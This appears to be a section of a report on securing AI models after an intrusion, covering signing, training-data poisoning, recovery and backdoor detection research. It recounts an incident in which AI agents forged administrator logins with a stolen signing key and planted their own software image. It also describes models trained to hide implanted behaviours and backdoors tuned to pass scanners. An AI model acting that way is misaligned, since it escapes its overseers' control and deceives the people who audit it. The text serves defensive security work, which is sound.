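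*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, that signs models of any format and size. It can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate, or a service called Sigstore. Sigstore commonly gives a short-lived signing certificate to anyone who logs in through an accepted identity provider, so after an identity compromise a forged login may be enough to sign a model in an employee's name. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where the lab can at least look for any that nobody there remembers making.

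Current signing covers little beyond the finished model files. In April 2025, Google described signing datasets as a future goal. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore doesn't cover where training data came from, and that the common formats for documenting a model's history have no cryptographic check. Sharif proposes a chain of signatures from the training data through to each answer the model gives.

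The July 2026 incident also shows why staff should identify software by its hash rather than its name. OpenAI's agents got an internal software store to save their own program image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. The agents also took the store's token-signing key and forged administrator logins. On July 19, agents running a different model found the key material in a readable part of the store and used it to gain administrator access again.

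### Tampering with what goes into training

An intruder can compromise a model without editing its weights by altering something that shapes its training. The finished model will still match its hash, because the lab recorded the hash after the tampering.

| What to check | What an intruder could change | How staff can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Which data the program loads, or how it calculates errors | Compare it with a reviewed copy from before the intrusion, then rebuild it |
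| Training data | Add examples that teach a hidden behaviour | Compare each file's hash, and trace every addition to its source |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Replace one that the lab later continues from | Compare each with its own recorded hash |
| Reward models, which score answers during training | Give high scores to behaviour the lab doesn't want | Compare hashes, then rescore a saved set of answers |
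| Safety filters | Lower a threshold or exempt certain accounts | Compare the filter's weights and all its settings |

The training data is the hardest part to check by reading. *SilentCall* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the data, predicted whether the attack succeeded.

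If a dataset has 100 million documents and 250 are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of containing any of them. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read about 1.2 million documents, and they would still have to recognize the poisoned one. In *SilentCall*'s experiment, the poisoned conversations differed from innocent ones only by a date in 2026 and one extra command that sent data out.

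Thiergart and colleagues would require labs to isolate outside data until it passes automated screening and human review. They acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Comparing hashes is more dependable, but it only helps with data the lab collected before the intruder arrived.

Staff therefore need to trace each model's lineage and identify the earliest date on which the intruder could have changed anything. Every stage of training after that date is suspect, and so is any model that learned from a suspect model's output. OpenAI took a similar approach for a different reason in July 2026, when it stopped training and running the research model behind most of the incident and the models derived from it.

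### When the lab has no trustworthy record

A lab without a protected manifest can look for copies that somebody else controls. A cloud partner may hold the version it received in March, or there may be an offline backup. If the partner's copy matches the lab's, nobody has changed the lab's file since March, unless the intruder altered both. If the two differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is genuine. Copies that update automatically from the same source don't count as independent, for the same reason that Maersk's 150 domain controllers didn't count as backups.

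The next option is to return to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat the later stages with verified code and data. This requires fairly little retraining if the intruder arrived during the final fine-tuning, but it can mean months of lost work if they arrived early in the main training run.

Retraining from scratch is the last resort, and it's worth the expense only if the lab can trust the inputs. Otherwise it may reintroduce the same behaviour. A lab usually can't retrain a model and compare hashes to check whether the first version was tampered with, because large training runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice.

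All of this is expensive, so testing is attractive. If tests could show that a suspect model contains no planted behaviour, the lab could keep it.

### Testing for planted behaviour

The problem became well known through the "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful during evaluation and turn harmful when given a cue as ordinary as the current year. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Detection has improved, especially for simple triggers.

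*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. Among models trained to give one fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned ones (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 25%. On a harder task, in which the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, whereas a 2 TB checkpoint at 16 bits has a trillion.

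For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison, much like a lab that has lost its records. The most successful method added each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments to some 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases. This overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt to insert it. Three methods that searched for the trigger without a list never found it.

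False alarms were also a problem. In one model, 97% of random candidates produced the bad behaviour, so a high score didn't identify the trigger. Also measuring how each candidate affected the model's internal calculations removed most of the false ones. Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. One made the model negative about a particular famous person whenever that person came up, and someone reading a list of words would notice this only if they already suspected it.

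Hughes and colleagues found that planted behaviour could move a model's score on a test of truthfulness by up to 10% while its other scores barely changed. A lab could treat such a shift as a warning sign, but Hughes and colleagues measured it against a clean model trained in the same way, which a lab without records lacks.

Other researchers have searched for hidden behaviours more generally. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted behaviours in 56 models, also trained many of the models not to confess, and had an AI investigator question all of them. The investigator's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was implanted. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to catch than models trained on documents describing it, and better training against confession made detection harder still, so an intruder can choose the training method that is harder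 to detect.

In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reported success on all seven AuditBench models it tested, by further training a limited part of each one. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their behaviour when triggered. This made the experiment cleaner but excluded models with fainter behaviours, which would worry a lab most.

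A test can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that turned hostile when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but an investigator who saw them would know what to try next.

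These results mean that testing can show that a model was altered but can't reliably show that it wasn't. Suppose, to apply Bayes' rule as in the earlier discussion of quiet watches, that there is a 30% chance that the intruder planted a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it catches only 20%, because the scanner's makers didn't consider that kind of trigger, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 26%. The lab doesn't know which detection rate applies. The intruder may have ensured that it is the lower one by running the published tests on the altered model and adjusting it until it passed.

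A lab can still use a suspect model while it prepares a replacement, if the work is low-risk and the model can't run commands, reach the internet or train other models. The lab can also monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors recognized with near-perfect accuracy when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, without information about the trigger. Researchers had built those models for the purpose, so the restrictions should stay in place until the lab has a model whose history it can verify.
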